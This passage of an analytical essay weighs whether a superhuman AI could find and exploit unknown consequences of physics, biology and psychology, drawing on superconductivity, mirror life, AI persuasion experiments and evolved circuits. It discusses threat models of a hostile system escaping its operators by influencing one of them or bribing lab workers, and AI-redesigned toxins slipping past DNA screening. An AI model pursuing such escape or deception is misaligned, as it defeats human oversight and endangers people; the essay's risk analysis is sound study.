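Larger objects are often even easier to predict. Fraser-Taliente (2025), in *Quantum field theories with many fields*, gives the example of a game of billiards. Simulating it atom by atom would require tracking about 10²³ quantities, but classical mechanics needs only the 22 balls and two cues. As in an effective field theory, small-scale details affect the larger scale only through a few measurable constants. A ball moving underwater, for example, pushes water aside, so it responds to a force as if its mass were m₀ + ½ρV, where m₀ is its real mass, V its volume and ρ the density of the water. We can therefore predict that a 2.7-gram ping-pong ball will behave as if its mass were about 19 grams, without tracking any water molecules.

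These shortcuts depend on knowing which details to leave out. That is hard for materials in which many particles strongly influence one another, because no detail is safe to ignore.

### "More Is Different"

The American physicist Philip Anderson gave the best-known account of this problem in his 1972 essay "More Is Different". He accepted that everything obeys the same basic laws, but denied that people could reconstruct the world from them. He argued that each level of size and complexity requires new concepts and generalisations, so "psychology is not applied biology, nor is biology applied chemistry".

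His main example was the shape of molecules. In ammonia, a nitrogen atom sits on one side of a triangle of three hydrogen atoms. It passes through the triangle and back about thirty billion times a second, so the molecule in its lowest-energy state is an equal mixture of both shapes, as one would expect from laws that are the same for both sides. Heavier molecules flip more slowly. A sugar molecule, with dozens of atoms, stays left-handed or right-handed for as long as anyone could observe it. Physicists call this symmetry breaking, which means that an object takes one of two forms even though the laws are the same for both. Someone who knew the laws but had seen only small molecules could easily fail to expect it.

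Fraser-Taliente agrees that more is different, "but only because our computers will never be big enough", which would make the obstacle a practical one. Other physicists believe it is more fundamental. What a machine with enormous computing power could work out depends partly on which view is right.

The nuclear physicists Thomas Luu and Ulf-G. Meißner argued in 2019 that effective field theories undermine claims of strong emergence, the idea that some large-scale behaviour does not follow from the behaviour of the parts. They pointed to atomic nuclei, which physicists can describe with theories connected to the theory of quarks, even though nuclei look nothing like the quarks inside them.

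Ellis (2020) replied in *On Effective Field Theories and Emergence* that this success does not extend to solids or living things. Luu and Meißner's method requires the large-scale theory to have the same symmetries as the particles underneath, and solids break those symmetries. For example, the laws are the same at every point in space, but the atoms of a crystal occupy particular places. The method also begins by choosing the objects that matter at the larger scale, such as protons or pions. Ellis argues that people learn what those objects are by observing the larger system, so the method does not derive the theory purely from the bottom up.

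Ellis's point about symmetry applies only to the narrow kind of theory that Luu and Meißner describe, because physicists do build effective field theories with broken symmetries, including the standard theory of pions. His point about choosing the objects is stronger, and Luu and Meißner nearly concede it when they call traditional calculations from quarks "all but impossible". If they are right about strong emergence, a system with enough computing power and good enough approximations could in principle discover new large-scale behaviour by calculation, whereas if Ellis is right, it would have to observe some of that behaviour first. Either way, people who know the basic laws can still be ignorant of much of what happens under them.

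### Two discoveries that nobody calculated in advance

A superconductor carries electric current with no resistance. Heike Kamerlingh Onnes discovered the effect in mercury in 1911. Physicists had the necessary quantum mechanics by the late 1920s, but they took until 1957 to explain how vibrations of a crystal can bind electrons into pairs that flow without loss. Many then believed that superconductivity could not occur much above 30 kelvin, or about −243°C.

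In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, at IBM's laboratory near Zurich, found signs of superconductivity at about 35 kelvin in a ceramic made of lanthanum, barium, copper and oxygen. Within a year other researchers had found a related copper oxide that superconducts at 93 kelvin, a temperature high enough to reach with cheap liquid nitrogen. The researchers made these discoveries by mixing and baking ordinary elements and measuring the results. Forty years later, physicists have no agreed theory of why the copper oxides superconduct.

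The electrons in these materials repel each other so strongly that each one's motion depends on where the others are. Theorists often study them with the Hubbard model, a drastic simplification in which electrons hop between points on a grid and have extra energy when two share a point. Each point has four possible states: empty, one electron with spin up, one with spin down, or both. A ten-by-ten grid therefore has 4¹⁰⁰ possible arrangements, about 10⁶⁰. The model's rules fit on one line, but physicists still dispute how much of the real materials' behaviour it captures.

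Another such discovery is giant magnetoresistance, which groups led by Albert Fert in France and Peter Grünberg in Germany found independently in 1988. Fert's group stacked layers of iron and chromium, each a few billionths of a metre thick, and found that a magnetic field cut the electrical resistance nearly in half at very low temperatures. The explanation is simple in hindsight. Electrons pass more easily through a magnetic layer when their spin is aligned with it. If all the layers point the same way, half the electrons pass easily through the whole stack, but if neighbouring layers point in opposite directions, every electron is impeded in some of them. By the end of 1997 IBM was selling hard disks that used the effect to read data.

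These cases support the argument's first premise, that there are usable regularities no human knows, much better than anything in particle physics does. An engineer in 1985 who knew all the relevant laws would still have been wrong about what a ceramic could do in liquid nitrogen. But the existence of such unknown regularities does not guarantee that any of them would be decisive. Neither discovery gave its finders sudden power over anyone else. The copper oxides are brittle and hard to make into wire, and engineers spent decades finding uses for them.

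Calculation is sometimes useful, however. In 2014 theorists in China predicted that a compound of hydrogen and sulphur would superconduct at around 200 kelvin under enormous pressure, and in 2015 experimenters in Germany reported superconductivity at 203 kelvin. This material superconducts by a mechanism that physicists had understood since 1957, so their approximations were reliable. A superhuman system could presumably make similar predictions wherever good approximations exist, and it might find better approximations for the copper oxides.

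### A question that no algorithm can answer

We may be unable to answer some questions about matter, however good our approximations are. A material's spectral gap is the energy needed to raise it from its lowest-energy state to the next one. If the gap stays above some fixed value as the material grows, small disturbances have little effect at low temperatures, but if it shrinks to zero, even the smallest amount of energy can excite the material.

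Toby Cubitt, David Perez-Garcia and Michael Wolf proved in 2015 that no algorithm can decide, for every material in a certain idealised class, whether it has a gap. Their proof builds on the halting problem, the task of telling whether any given computer program will eventually stop or run for ever. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program. Cubitt and colleagues designed two-dimensional grids of particles whose lowest-energy state encodes the running of a program, and chose the forces between neighbouring particles so that the gap depends on whether the program stops. An algorithm that could always tell whether there is a gap would therefore solve the halting problem.

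The proof has little direct bearing on real materials. It concerns infinitely large grids, and a large enough computer could calculate the gap for any finite piece. The particles have an extremely large number of possible states, and the forces between them are highly artificial. The result also rules out only a method that works in every case, so a theorist may still settle the question for a particular material.

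Cubitt and colleagues showed that such a grid can appear to have no gap at every size up to some threshold and then suddenly acquire one, and that no general method can calculate the threshold. Experiments on small samples would then be misleading about larger ones. Nobody has shown that any ordinary material behaves like this. If one did, an AI would have no general method for predicting the change either.

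### Does it matter for safety that nobody can do the calculations?

The difference between knowing laws and knowing their consequences was important in a 2024 debate about formal verification, which uses deduction from precisely stated rules to guarantee that a system will behave in a certain way. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argued that the method would not provide strong guarantees about the physical world, because physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of formal rules.

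Steve Omohundro is a computer scientist who wants engineers to design hardware and software that they can prove safe. In *Request for areas of confusion about AI safety and formal physics* (2024), he complained of "a lot of misunderstanding and skepticism about the current state of physics" in debates about AI safety. Commenting on Dickson's post, he cited Carroll and argued that the unsolved problems of physics do not affect AI safety, at least in the near term. He expected hostile AI systems to look for flaws in people's models of the world. But he thought people could use known physics to calculate how much time and energy a system would need to reach conditions where the models fail, for example by making a black hole.

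Another commenter replied that nobody knows what the Standard Model predicts for most everyday phenomena, because the calculations are impossibly large, so nobody would notice if some fact about turbulence or manufacturing contradicted the theory. The commenter also argued that the errors in Newton's theory of gravity had looked like random noise until Einstein supplied a better theory. That is only partly true, since astronomers knew by 1859 that Mercury's orbit did not fit Newton's theory, though some blamed an unseen planet.

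A third participant, who had worked on molecular simulations, defended Omohundro by describing how physicists could get from the Standard Model to the freezing point of water. They can calculate the mass of the proton from the theory of quarks on a supercomputer. They need approximations to get from protons and neutrons to an oxygen nucleus, but after that they need to consider only nuclei, electrons and light, and the theory of those has passed tests to about one part in a hundred million. Each step loses some accuracy, but physicists generally know what they are leaving out. As evidence that researchers don't just adjust their approximations until they get the answer they already know, the commenter pointed out that density functional theory gave values that were too small for an important property of semiconductors for decades, and that the field did not hide the error with convenient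 corrections.

The sceptic was not persuaded, and argued that someone who knew quantum field theory but had never seen water freeze could not predict details such as the unusual forms of ice that appear under high pressure. Engineers get most of their knowledge from measurements of large-scale behaviour, and they build in wide margins to suppress effects they cannot model.

Omohundro's defender showed that there is little reason to expect a new law to appear when water freezes, while the sceptic showed that people can know the laws without knowing what water will do. Both can be right, because they were mostly answering different questions, and the argument about AI depends only on the sceptic's claim. Omohundro's energy calculation could help people keep a system away from conditions where the known laws fail. But they couldn't use it to work out what the system could do in ordinary conditions,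 where those laws hold and most of their consequences are unknown.

Omohundro had a good reply to the claim that unpredictable systems allow no guarantees. People can sometimes prove a limit on a system without simulating it. A weight of mass m on an ideal spring obeys m d²x/dt² = −kx, where x is its distance from the resting point and k is the stiffness of the spring. Its total energy E = ½mv² + ½kx², where v is its speed, therefore never changes, so the weight can never move further than √(2E/k) from the resting point. The rule against making gold from lead by chemistry is a limit of the same kind. Critics doubted that anyone would find such simple limits for brains or large neural networks. Jobst Heitzig, replying to Omohundro's message, raised the more basic objection that people can prove things only about a model, and every model is wrong to some extent.

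### Which unknowns the argument needs

The argument is strongest when it relies on unknown consequences of known laws and on unknown particular facts, rather than on unknown laws. Physicists have good evidence against new forces that ordinary machines could use, but no comparable evidence that they have worked out what the known forces can do.

However, the difficulty of working out these consequences limits an AI as well as people. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) takes the danger from superintelligence seriously but expects such systems to remain subject to physics and computational complexity. A superhuman system could not store 2³⁰⁰ numbers or solve the halting problem. Where no good approximation exists, it would have to experiment, as Bednorz and Müller did, or act on a guess. Chaos, the rapid growth of small errors in systems such as the weather, would also limit its predictions.

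These limits hinder evaluators more than they hinder a system looking for something to exploit. Evaluators who want to rule out every dangerous consequence of the known laws have to deal with even the hardest cases. The system needs only one usable consequence, and it can search where calculation is easy or where people have already published the measurements.

Discovering unknown facts about particular organisms or objects may require even less calculation. Ellis notes that natural selection and human design both break symmetries, so the structure of an organism or a manufactured object depends on its history as well as on the laws of physics. Nobody could deduce the layout of a memory chip from the Standard Model, but an investigator can look for a flaw in the chip without solving any equations of quantum mechanics.

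## How much is still unknown about living things and human minds?

Biologists have far more individual facts left to discover than physicists do. Every electron is identical to every other, so physicists who measure one have in effect measured them all. A person's genome differs from the standard human reference at four to five million positions, and a drug that cures one patient may harm another. Living things also have no design documents like the ones an engineer can check to learn what part of a chip does. Natural selection kept whatever worked, and one part often ended up with several unrelated functions. In ducks, a protein that helps the lens of the eye bend light is also an enzyme that processes lactic acid elsewhere in the body.

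### Genes with no known function

In 2016 researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute made a bacterium with only 473 genes, fewer than any other organism known to grow by itself in a laboratory. They had removed almost every gene it could live without, but did not know what 149 of the remaining genes did. Later work reduced that number to about 90. A group at the University of California, San Diego, found in 2019 that about 35 per cent of the genes in *E. coli*, probably the most studied bacterium, lacked experimental evidence of what they do. AI systems can now predict the shapes of most proteins, which gives clues to their functions, but biologists usually have to confirm those functions in living cells.

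Genes affect one another, so counting them one at a time understates how much is unknown. In 2016 a team led from the University of Toronto reported on more than 23 million strains of yeast, each with changes to two genes. In about 900,000 cases, the two changes together had an effect that their separate effects did not predict. Humans have about 20,000 genes that code for proteins, which makes 200 million pairs and more than a trillion sets of three.

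Brains are also poorly understood. Biologists published the wiring of a roundworm's 302 neurons in 1986, but they still cannot predict the worm's behaviour from the map, which does not show how strong the connections are or how chemicals in the worm's body change them. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and nobody has mapped one in that detail.

These figures measure how much people have yet to discover, but not how much of it anyone could use to do harm. Most of the unexplained genes in a bacterium probably do routine maintenance. A superhuman system would start with the same gaps in knowledge, and it could fill many of them only by experimenting on living cells, which takes time. Mirror life is a more informative case, because specialists overlooked its danger for years.

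### Mirror life

Many molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Living things use only one form of most of them. Their proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, and their DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror organism would use the opposite form of each. Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, but a complete one should be able to live and reproduce, because chemical reactions between mirror-image molecules work just as well as the originals.

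The idea of mirror-image life appealed to biologists for years. Enzymes in the body have trouble breaking down mirror-image proteins, so drugs made of these proteins might last longer. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* recounts that the geneticist George Church and the writer Ed Regis, in their 2012 book *Regenesis*, suggested that mirror organisms would be safe to experiment with because they would not interact with the rest of life. Factories could use mirror microbes that no natural virus could infect. Other researchers made mirror-image proteins and pieces of mirror DNA, and a few began working towards a whole mirror cell.

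In December 2024 a group of 38 scientists concluded in the journal *Science* that "mirror bacteria and other mirror organisms should not be created" (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life*). The group included Church and Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota who had been working towards a mirror cell and gave it up. According to McCarty and Moorhouse's *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, the 300-page technical report behind the article warned that such organisms could spread across the world, fatally infect people and drive vulnerable species to extinction.

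The group had no mirror bacterium to study, so they reasoned from established biology. Immune systems, and the viruses that kill bacteria, recognise bacteria largely by how their molecules fit together. Many of the microbes that eat bacteria depend on enzymes that would not fit a mirror cell. A mirror bacterium could still do damage if it had food and room to grow. Some nutrients are identical to their mirror images, so it could use them, and if few organisms could recognise or digest it, its numbers could grow largely unchecked. Enthusiasts had inferred from the same molecular mismatch that mirror life would be isolated and therefore harmless. Doctors already knew that people born with severe immune defects can die of infections that others hardly notice.

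All of this was an unknown consequence of known facts. Louis Pasteur discovered the handedness of molecules in 1848, and the relevant immunology had been in textbooks for decades. Yet twelve years passed between *Regenesis* and the warning, and Church contributed to both. This is good evidence for the first premise of the argument about AI, because it shows that experts can think hard about a subject, know every relevant fact and still miss a consequence that might matter to the whole world. It is also evidence that people can find such a consequence by reasoning, well before anyone can act on it.

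Some biologists think the danger is less certain than the warning suggests. *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* says that some ordinary bacteria have capsules containing mirror-form amino acids, and that the immune system can make antibodies against them. Mammals would therefore be "not completely defenseless", though the part of the immune response that depends on cutting proteins into pieces would probably fail. The paper also says nobody can be sure that mirror life doesn't already exist on Earth. *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria* criticizes the discussion for focusing mostly on the dangers, and says that how the organisms would behave in laboratories and clinics is still uncertain.

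Biologists can reduce the uncertainty without making a mirror organism. *Microbial Primer* suggests growing ordinary bacteria on mirror-image nutrients. By symmetry, an ordinary bacterium in a mirror environment should do as well as a mirror bacterium would in ours.

Scientists met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to examine the warning, and that year UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on making mirror organisms. John Glass of the Venter Institute, another of the 38, told Nature that "pretty much everyone agrees" that creating mirror life is a very bad idea. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) quotes him but adds that preventing it is harder than it sounds. Mirror molecules could lead to useful medicines, so researchers have to decide which steps towards a living cell to forbid. *How Seriously Should We Take The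 Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) reports that some researchers were still pressing for a ban or heavy restrictions in June 2026.

There may still be time before anyone can make a mirror organism. *The story of mirror life* (2025) gives estimates of 10 to 50 years and quotes the biologist Jack Szostak on the difficulty: "If there are only a few hard parts, who knows?" *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, by Glickstein and four colleagues at the research institute RAND, gives a range of 10 to 30 years. RAND published it in November 2026 to give officials a common set of facts, and still described the policy discussions as "emerging". A superhuman system might make a mirror organism possible sooner, but it would need laboratories as well as ideas.

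### A safeguard that relied on known dangers

Companies that make DNA to order check each order against proteins known to be dangerous. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, found that the checking software often missed versions of these proteins that AI had redesigned. Before the software was repaired, one program flagged about 23 per cent of them; afterwards, the programs flagged 72 per cent on average, according to *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* (Ticong, 2025). *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* (2025) gives a figure of 97 per cent after the repair for the versions the researchers judged more likely to work. The researchers did everything on computers, as Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* notes, so nobody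 knows how many of the redesigned proteins would have worked.

### Yudkowsky's inference from illusions

Yudkowsky's claim that a superintelligence could defeat people by "magic" rests partly on a list of odd things that brains do. The list, in *AGI Ruin* on MIRI's website, includes optical illusions, hypnosis, psychosis, mania and the afterimages that follow a strong stimulus. He doesn't state the inference, but it seems to be that people came across these effects without much systematic searching, so a system that searched far better would find others and could use them to control what people do.

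Psychology offers some support for expecting such surprises. In 1965 the American psychologist Celeste McCollough reported that people who had looked at coloured stripes for a few minutes afterwards saw faint colours on black and white stripes. In a 1975 experiment, fifteen minutes of looking produced an effect that lasted about three months. Hardly anyone would have guessed that a pattern could alter a person's vision for that long. Images can also do physical harm. In December 1997 flashing colours in a Japanese television cartoon sent nearly 700 people to hospital, most of them children and many with seizures. Doctors knew that flashing light could cause seizures in a small minority of people, but the broadcaster had not expected it.

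Visual illusions, hypnosis, seizures and psychosis all fall far short of controlling what people do. Looking at McCollough's stripes makes other stripes look tinted and has no other known effect. If an illusion makes one of two equal lines look longer, the viewer can measure the lines and act on the measurement. Hypnosis usually needs a willing subject, and many people hardly respond to it. Seizures and psychosis disable people but don't make them carry out anyone's plan.

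The CIA spent much of the 1950s and 1960s looking for ways to control minds with drugs, hypnosis and other techniques, and found no dependable method. Advertisers and fraudsters also have strong reasons to look for one. Their failure, like the CIA's, is some evidence that no such method is easy to find, although a superhuman system could search in ways that they could not.

The closest laboratory evidence for Yudkowsky's inference comes from work on images. Tiny changes to a picture, often too faint for people to notice, can make an image-recognition program mistake one thing for another. In 2018 Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues at Google designed changes that fooled several programs at once, then showed the altered pictures to people for about a fifteenth of a second. The changes also made people more likely to misidentify what they saw.

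In 2023 Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues showed people two copies of a picture, altered in different ways, and asked them which looked more like a cat, for example. Participants could look for as long as they liked. They were somewhat more likely than chance to pick the copy that the researchers had altered to look more cat-like to a machine, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 steps on a scale of 0 to 255.

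So an automated search can find patterns that influence people who cannot say what influenced them. But the influence was slight, the question had no right answer, and the participants had nothing at stake. Neither experiment showed that such patterns could change a belief or decision that a person cared about.

### What changes people's minds in conversation

Experiments on political persuasion test the inference more directly by measuring changes in opinion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, run between December 2024 and May 2025. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI model for about nine minutes on average, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers used 19 models and 707 issues, and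 told each model which position to argue for. They compared the results with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

The average version moved opinion by 9.4 points. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move it by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of one model, GPT-4o, remained.

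To find out why the models were persuasive, the researchers randomly assigned each conversation one of eight strategies. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques psychologists recommend, such as recasting an argument to suit the listener's moral values, did worse than the bare instruction. Giving a model personal information about the participant added less than half a point. The number of checkable claims the models made accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness between versions, and for 75 per cent among models that their developers had trained for general use.

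One part of the study came close to a blind search for unknown ways to persuade people. The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would change a person's opinion most, and used it to pick the best of at least twelve candidate replies at every turn. This method doesn't require an explanation of why a reply works, so it could have picked up an influence that no psychologist had described. It added 2.3 points to the persuasiveness of two open models and less than one point to that of the leading commercial ones. Where it helped most, it also increased the number of factual claims, which looks like greater use of a familiar influence. However, the method could choose only among replies that the first model had already written, so it would have missed any stranger influence that those replies didn't contain.

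Fact-checking found 19 per cent of the claims in these "factual arguments" inaccurate, and the most persuasive versions were often the least accurate. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to use facts, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 per cent. But the false claims don't seem to have made the arguments more persuasive, since telling another model to make up facts did not increase its effect.

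In later experiments, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the issues and paid them to prepare. AI still moved opinion 4.6 points more than they did. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent across the groups of human persuaders. When participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity, those who talked to an AI gave about 15 pence more on average than those who talked to professional fundraisers.

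This lead seems to have come from how fast and how much the AI wrote. It answered in under a second and wrote 294 words at a time, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match, it made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Psychologists have known since the 1980s that people who don't think closely about an issue may treat the number of arguments as a sign of their strength. Hackenburg and colleagues cannot tell whether that explains their results, but they found that participants were very poor at noticing which claims were false.

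Five to ten months later, the average shift the AI produced among people who answered again had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months.

These results are evidence against the models tested already having a hidden way to take over a person's judgement through a short exchange of text. If they had one, we would expect large effects that did not depend on how much they wrote, and the researchers found no such effects. The results are much weaker evidence about a superhuman system. The participants were paid volunteers discussing politics with a stranger, and the models could not use a voice, pictures or a relationship built over months. An evaluator also can't learn much from an average about the most susceptible person in a group, and a system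 trying to escape its operators' control might need to influence only one of them. A widely used system would also have many chances to experiment, since hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week.

A hostile system might not need to exploit any undiscovered feature of the human mind. In one of Yudkowsky's scenarios, an AI gets its laboratory work done by bribing or persuading someone who does not know they are dealing with an AI. Bribery and deception are old methods, and evaluators can already test for both.

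## Have automated searches already used physical effects their designers did not know about?

Automated searches have already used such effects in electronics, with programs far simpler than today's AI. The clearest cases come from evolvable hardware, a field in which a program modelled on natural selection designs circuits. The program makes random circuits, scores them, and produces new ones by copying and altering the best. Most researchers score the circuits in simulation, which includes only the effects someone has put into it. A few have instead built every candidate in real hardware and measured what it did, so any physical effect that raised a circuit's score could help it survive.

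### Thompson's tone detector

Adrian Thompson's *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1996) reports such a search, run at the University of Sussex on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that software can rewire. The search used a 10 by 10 corner of the chip's 64 by 64 grid of cells. Each cell could combine signals from its four neighbours by a simple logical rule and pass the result on. A string of 1,800 bits, 18 for each cell, specified the whole circuit. No setting could damage the chip, so the program was free to try any of them.

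The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kilohertz (kHz) square wave from a 10 kHz one. A square wave is a voltage that jumps back and forth between two levels, and 1 kHz is a thousand cycles per second. The output was supposed to stay at 5 volts for one wave and 0 volts for the other. An engineer would normally time the waves with a clock, or with a resistor and a capacitor, but Thompson provided neither. A signal passes through a cell in a few billionths of a second, and the waves take roughly 100,000 times longer to repeat. Many people thought that a hundred such cells could not do the job.

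The search went as follows:

1. The program generated 50 random strings of 1,800 bits.
2. It loaded each string onto the chip and played ten half-second bursts of sound-frequency signal, five of each tone in random order, while a circuit beside the chip added up the output voltage during each burst.
3. It scored the string by the difference between the average output for one tone and the average output for the other.
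4. It copied the best string unchanged into the next generation. To make the other 49, it favoured parents with high scores, so that the best string had on average twice as many offspring as a middling one.
5. It spliced two parents together 70 per cent of the time, and flipped an average of 2.7 bits in each new string.
6. It went back to step 2, and did so for 5,000 generations.

Each test took about five seconds, so the roughly 250,000 tests took between two and three weeks. Thompson worked on another project while they ran, but he had thought about the scoring beforehand. In earlier experiments he had checked only whether the output was above or below a threshold, and the search had failed because small improvements did not raise the score. He also had to adjust the formula so that a circuit that copied its input to its output would score zero.

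None of the first 50 circuits could do the task. After 220 generations, the best one roughly copied its input. After 2,550, it produced waveforms that Thompson said would seem "utterly absurd to a digital designer". By generation 3,500, the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope, an instrument that displays a voltage as it changes. The last stray spikes had gone by about generation 4,100.

The waveforms looked absurd because the cells were not working as logic gates. Engineers build logic gates from transistors, which they use as switches that are either fully on or fully off. Between those states, a transistor acts as an amplifier, and its voltage varies smoothly. Digital designers avoid that range, but Thompson's scoring rule did not penalise circuits for using it.

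### Cells that mattered without being connected

To find out how the circuit worked, Thompson first discarded every cell that had no path to the output, which left about half of them. He then went back to the full circuit and wrote a program that held cells at a fixed value, one after another, and released a cell only if the circuit performed worse. Some cells had so little influence that he had to watch the oscilloscope for several minutes to see it.

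Thompson found that 32 cells mattered, and that some of these had no path to the output. Holding the output of one of these unconnected cells constant badly degraded the circuit. Thompson thought these cells probably affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic fields, but he did not establish which. Electrical engineers knew about both effects, but nobody knew that one of them could help to distinguish two tones in this corner of this chip, so this was an unknown particular.

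Many retellings exaggerate how fragile the circuit was. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from the field, says that it worked only in the temperature conditions of the laboratory. Thompson found that it worked perfectly across the ten-degree range in which it had evolved, centred on about 31°C. He also tested the chip at 43°C and 23.5°C. At each temperature, the output for one of the tones flickered to the wrong voltage for a small fraction of the time.

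He also moved the circuit to a different part of the same chip. The best string lost about 7 per cent of its score there, but another string in the final population was already within 0.1 per cent of perfect. The search recovered perfect performance after 100 more generations, or about seven hours of testing.

Other evolved circuits deserve the reputation more. Research of this kind almost stopped after the manufacturer withdrew Thompson's chip, because it kept the settings format of newer models secret. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, revived it with a cheap modern chip whose format hobbyists had worked out. They first put the same hand-designed oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular pulse, on four chips of the same model. Its frequency ranged from 9.365 to 9.912 million cycles per second, a spread of almost 6 per cent.

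They then evolved an oscillator on one chip and copied it to three others. It gave no output on two of them and ran at a very different frequency on the third. When they heated the original chip to 62°C, the frequency rose sharply and then the output stopped, but the output returned once the chip had cooled. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* later reported a replication of Thompson's tone detector on a modern chip. *Evolution in Materio* describes a tone detector that researchers evolved in liquid crystal rather than on a chip, although some of their attempts failed.

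Thompson had already proposed to remedy the fragility by testing every candidate circuit on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. A circuit that depends on the quirks of one chip would then score badly. According to Whitley and colleagues, he later built apparatus for this, called the Evolvatron. A search can therefore select for effects that carry over from one device to another, provided that it tests candidates on several devices.

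### The evolved radio

In 2002 Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, described a search whose result surprised them more. Paul Layzell had built a board on which a program could connect ten transistors in almost any way through a grid of electronic switches. He wanted an oscillator that ran at 25 kHz without a capacitor, the part that normally sets the pace. Randomly connected transistors hardly ever oscillate, so he had to reward any output at all, even noise, to get the search started. For frequencies above 60 cycles per second the score was

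a + k × (f_min/f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)

where a is the strength of the output, f is its average frequency, f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest of 20 readings taken over two thousandths of a second, and k is a constant. The cut-off at 60 was there to stop a circuit from scoring well by picking up the hum of the British mains supply, at 50 cycles per second. The experimenters had thought of one outside signal and blocked it.

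Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators. Some other circuits also scored well, but an oscilloscope showed that their output was weak and its frequency unstable. They were amplifying radio waves from computers elsewhere in the laboratory, which happened to be steady enough during those two thousandths of a second to score well.

A radio needs an aerial and an input that draws almost no current. The experimenters got a clue to the input from many of the circuits that did not oscillate. When someone put a hand near the board, the output voltage of these circuits rose and stayed up until the person touched something earthed. Instruments for measuring static charge behave like this because their inputs have a very high resistance. Here the input was a set of copper tracks on the board, connected to an open switch with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms. The tracks also acted as the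 aerial. Boing Boing's *An experiment in self-evolving circuits spontaneously invented the radio* (2002) quotes a press report that says finding the aerial took "exhaustive testing".

Other circuits on the board also depended on odd conditions. One stopped working whenever somebody unplugged the oscilloscope, because it was using the oscilloscope as a path to earth. Some oscillators stopped when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Reloading such a circuit made it work with the iron on or off, but only if the program set the switches in the original order. This may be because that order left a particular charge behind.

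The experimenters never fully explained the ten successful oscillators. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30 per cent, and a simulation that included all the stray capacitance the experimenters expected did not oscillate.

Bird and Layzell argue that no simulation could have produced the radio, because a programmer has to decide beforehand which outside influences can affect a simulated circuit. They knew of only one earlier device that had developed a new sensor in this way. In 1958 the British cybernetician Gordon Pask passed current through a solution of iron salts, and threads of metal grew between the electrodes. He supplied more current when the threads responded as he wanted, and after about half a day the device could distinguish a tone of 50 cycles per second from one of 100.

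Everyone in the laboratory knew that computers give off radio waves, but they had not realised that this scoring rule would reward a circuit on this board for receiving them. They noticed from the output that something was wrong before they had any idea that radio was involved.

### Strange designs from simulations

More recent AI design work has mostly used simulation. *Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design*, by Karahan, Liu and colleagues, presented wireless chips designed at Princeton University at the end of 2024. The researchers trained a neural network to predict how a metal structure on a chip would handle very high-frequency signals, then used a program to search for shapes that would behave as they wanted. Live Science's *AI-designed chips are so weird that 'humans cannot really understand them'* reports that this took hours instead of weeks. Kaushik Sengupta, who led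 the research, told The Engineer that the structures look random and that "humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better".

These chips used known physics in unfamiliar ways. Physicists have known the laws of electromagnetism since the 1860s, and engineers can use them to calculate how any given shape will behave. But nobody had a simple explanation of why these shapes worked, or a reason to try them. The Princeton team was able to check a handful without such an explanation, by making them and measuring their performance.

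The method has since spread. According to Princeton University's *Princeton will lead U.S. effort to design better chips for wireless communication* (2025), Sengupta is directing a $10 million project with government and industry to automate more of this work. In 2026 *Large-scale data-driven inverse EM design based on metacircuit-embedded surface* described three surfaces for controlling electromagnetic waves that researchers designed with a neural network and then built. These designs should also work more reliably than Thompson's when copied onto other hardware, because a search in simulation cannot come to depend on a flaw in one chip that the simulation leaves out. Engineers in Florida report in FAMU-FSU College of Engineering's *Engineering Researchers Use AI and 3D Printing to Reinvent Microwave Circuit Design* that their devices still perform well when manufacturing varies slightly.

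An automated search for better gravitational-wave detectors turned up a neglected idea. The American detector LIGO splits a laser beam, sends the halves along two four-kilometre arms, and compares them when they return. A passing gravitational wave changes the length of one arm relative to the other by less than the width of a proton. Just ten mirrors and beam splitters can be arranged in more than 100 million ways. *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2023; journal version 2025) starts with a grid of beam splitters, each with mirrors on all four sides. Gradually changing the settings, for example by making a mirror almost transparent, turns one layout into another.

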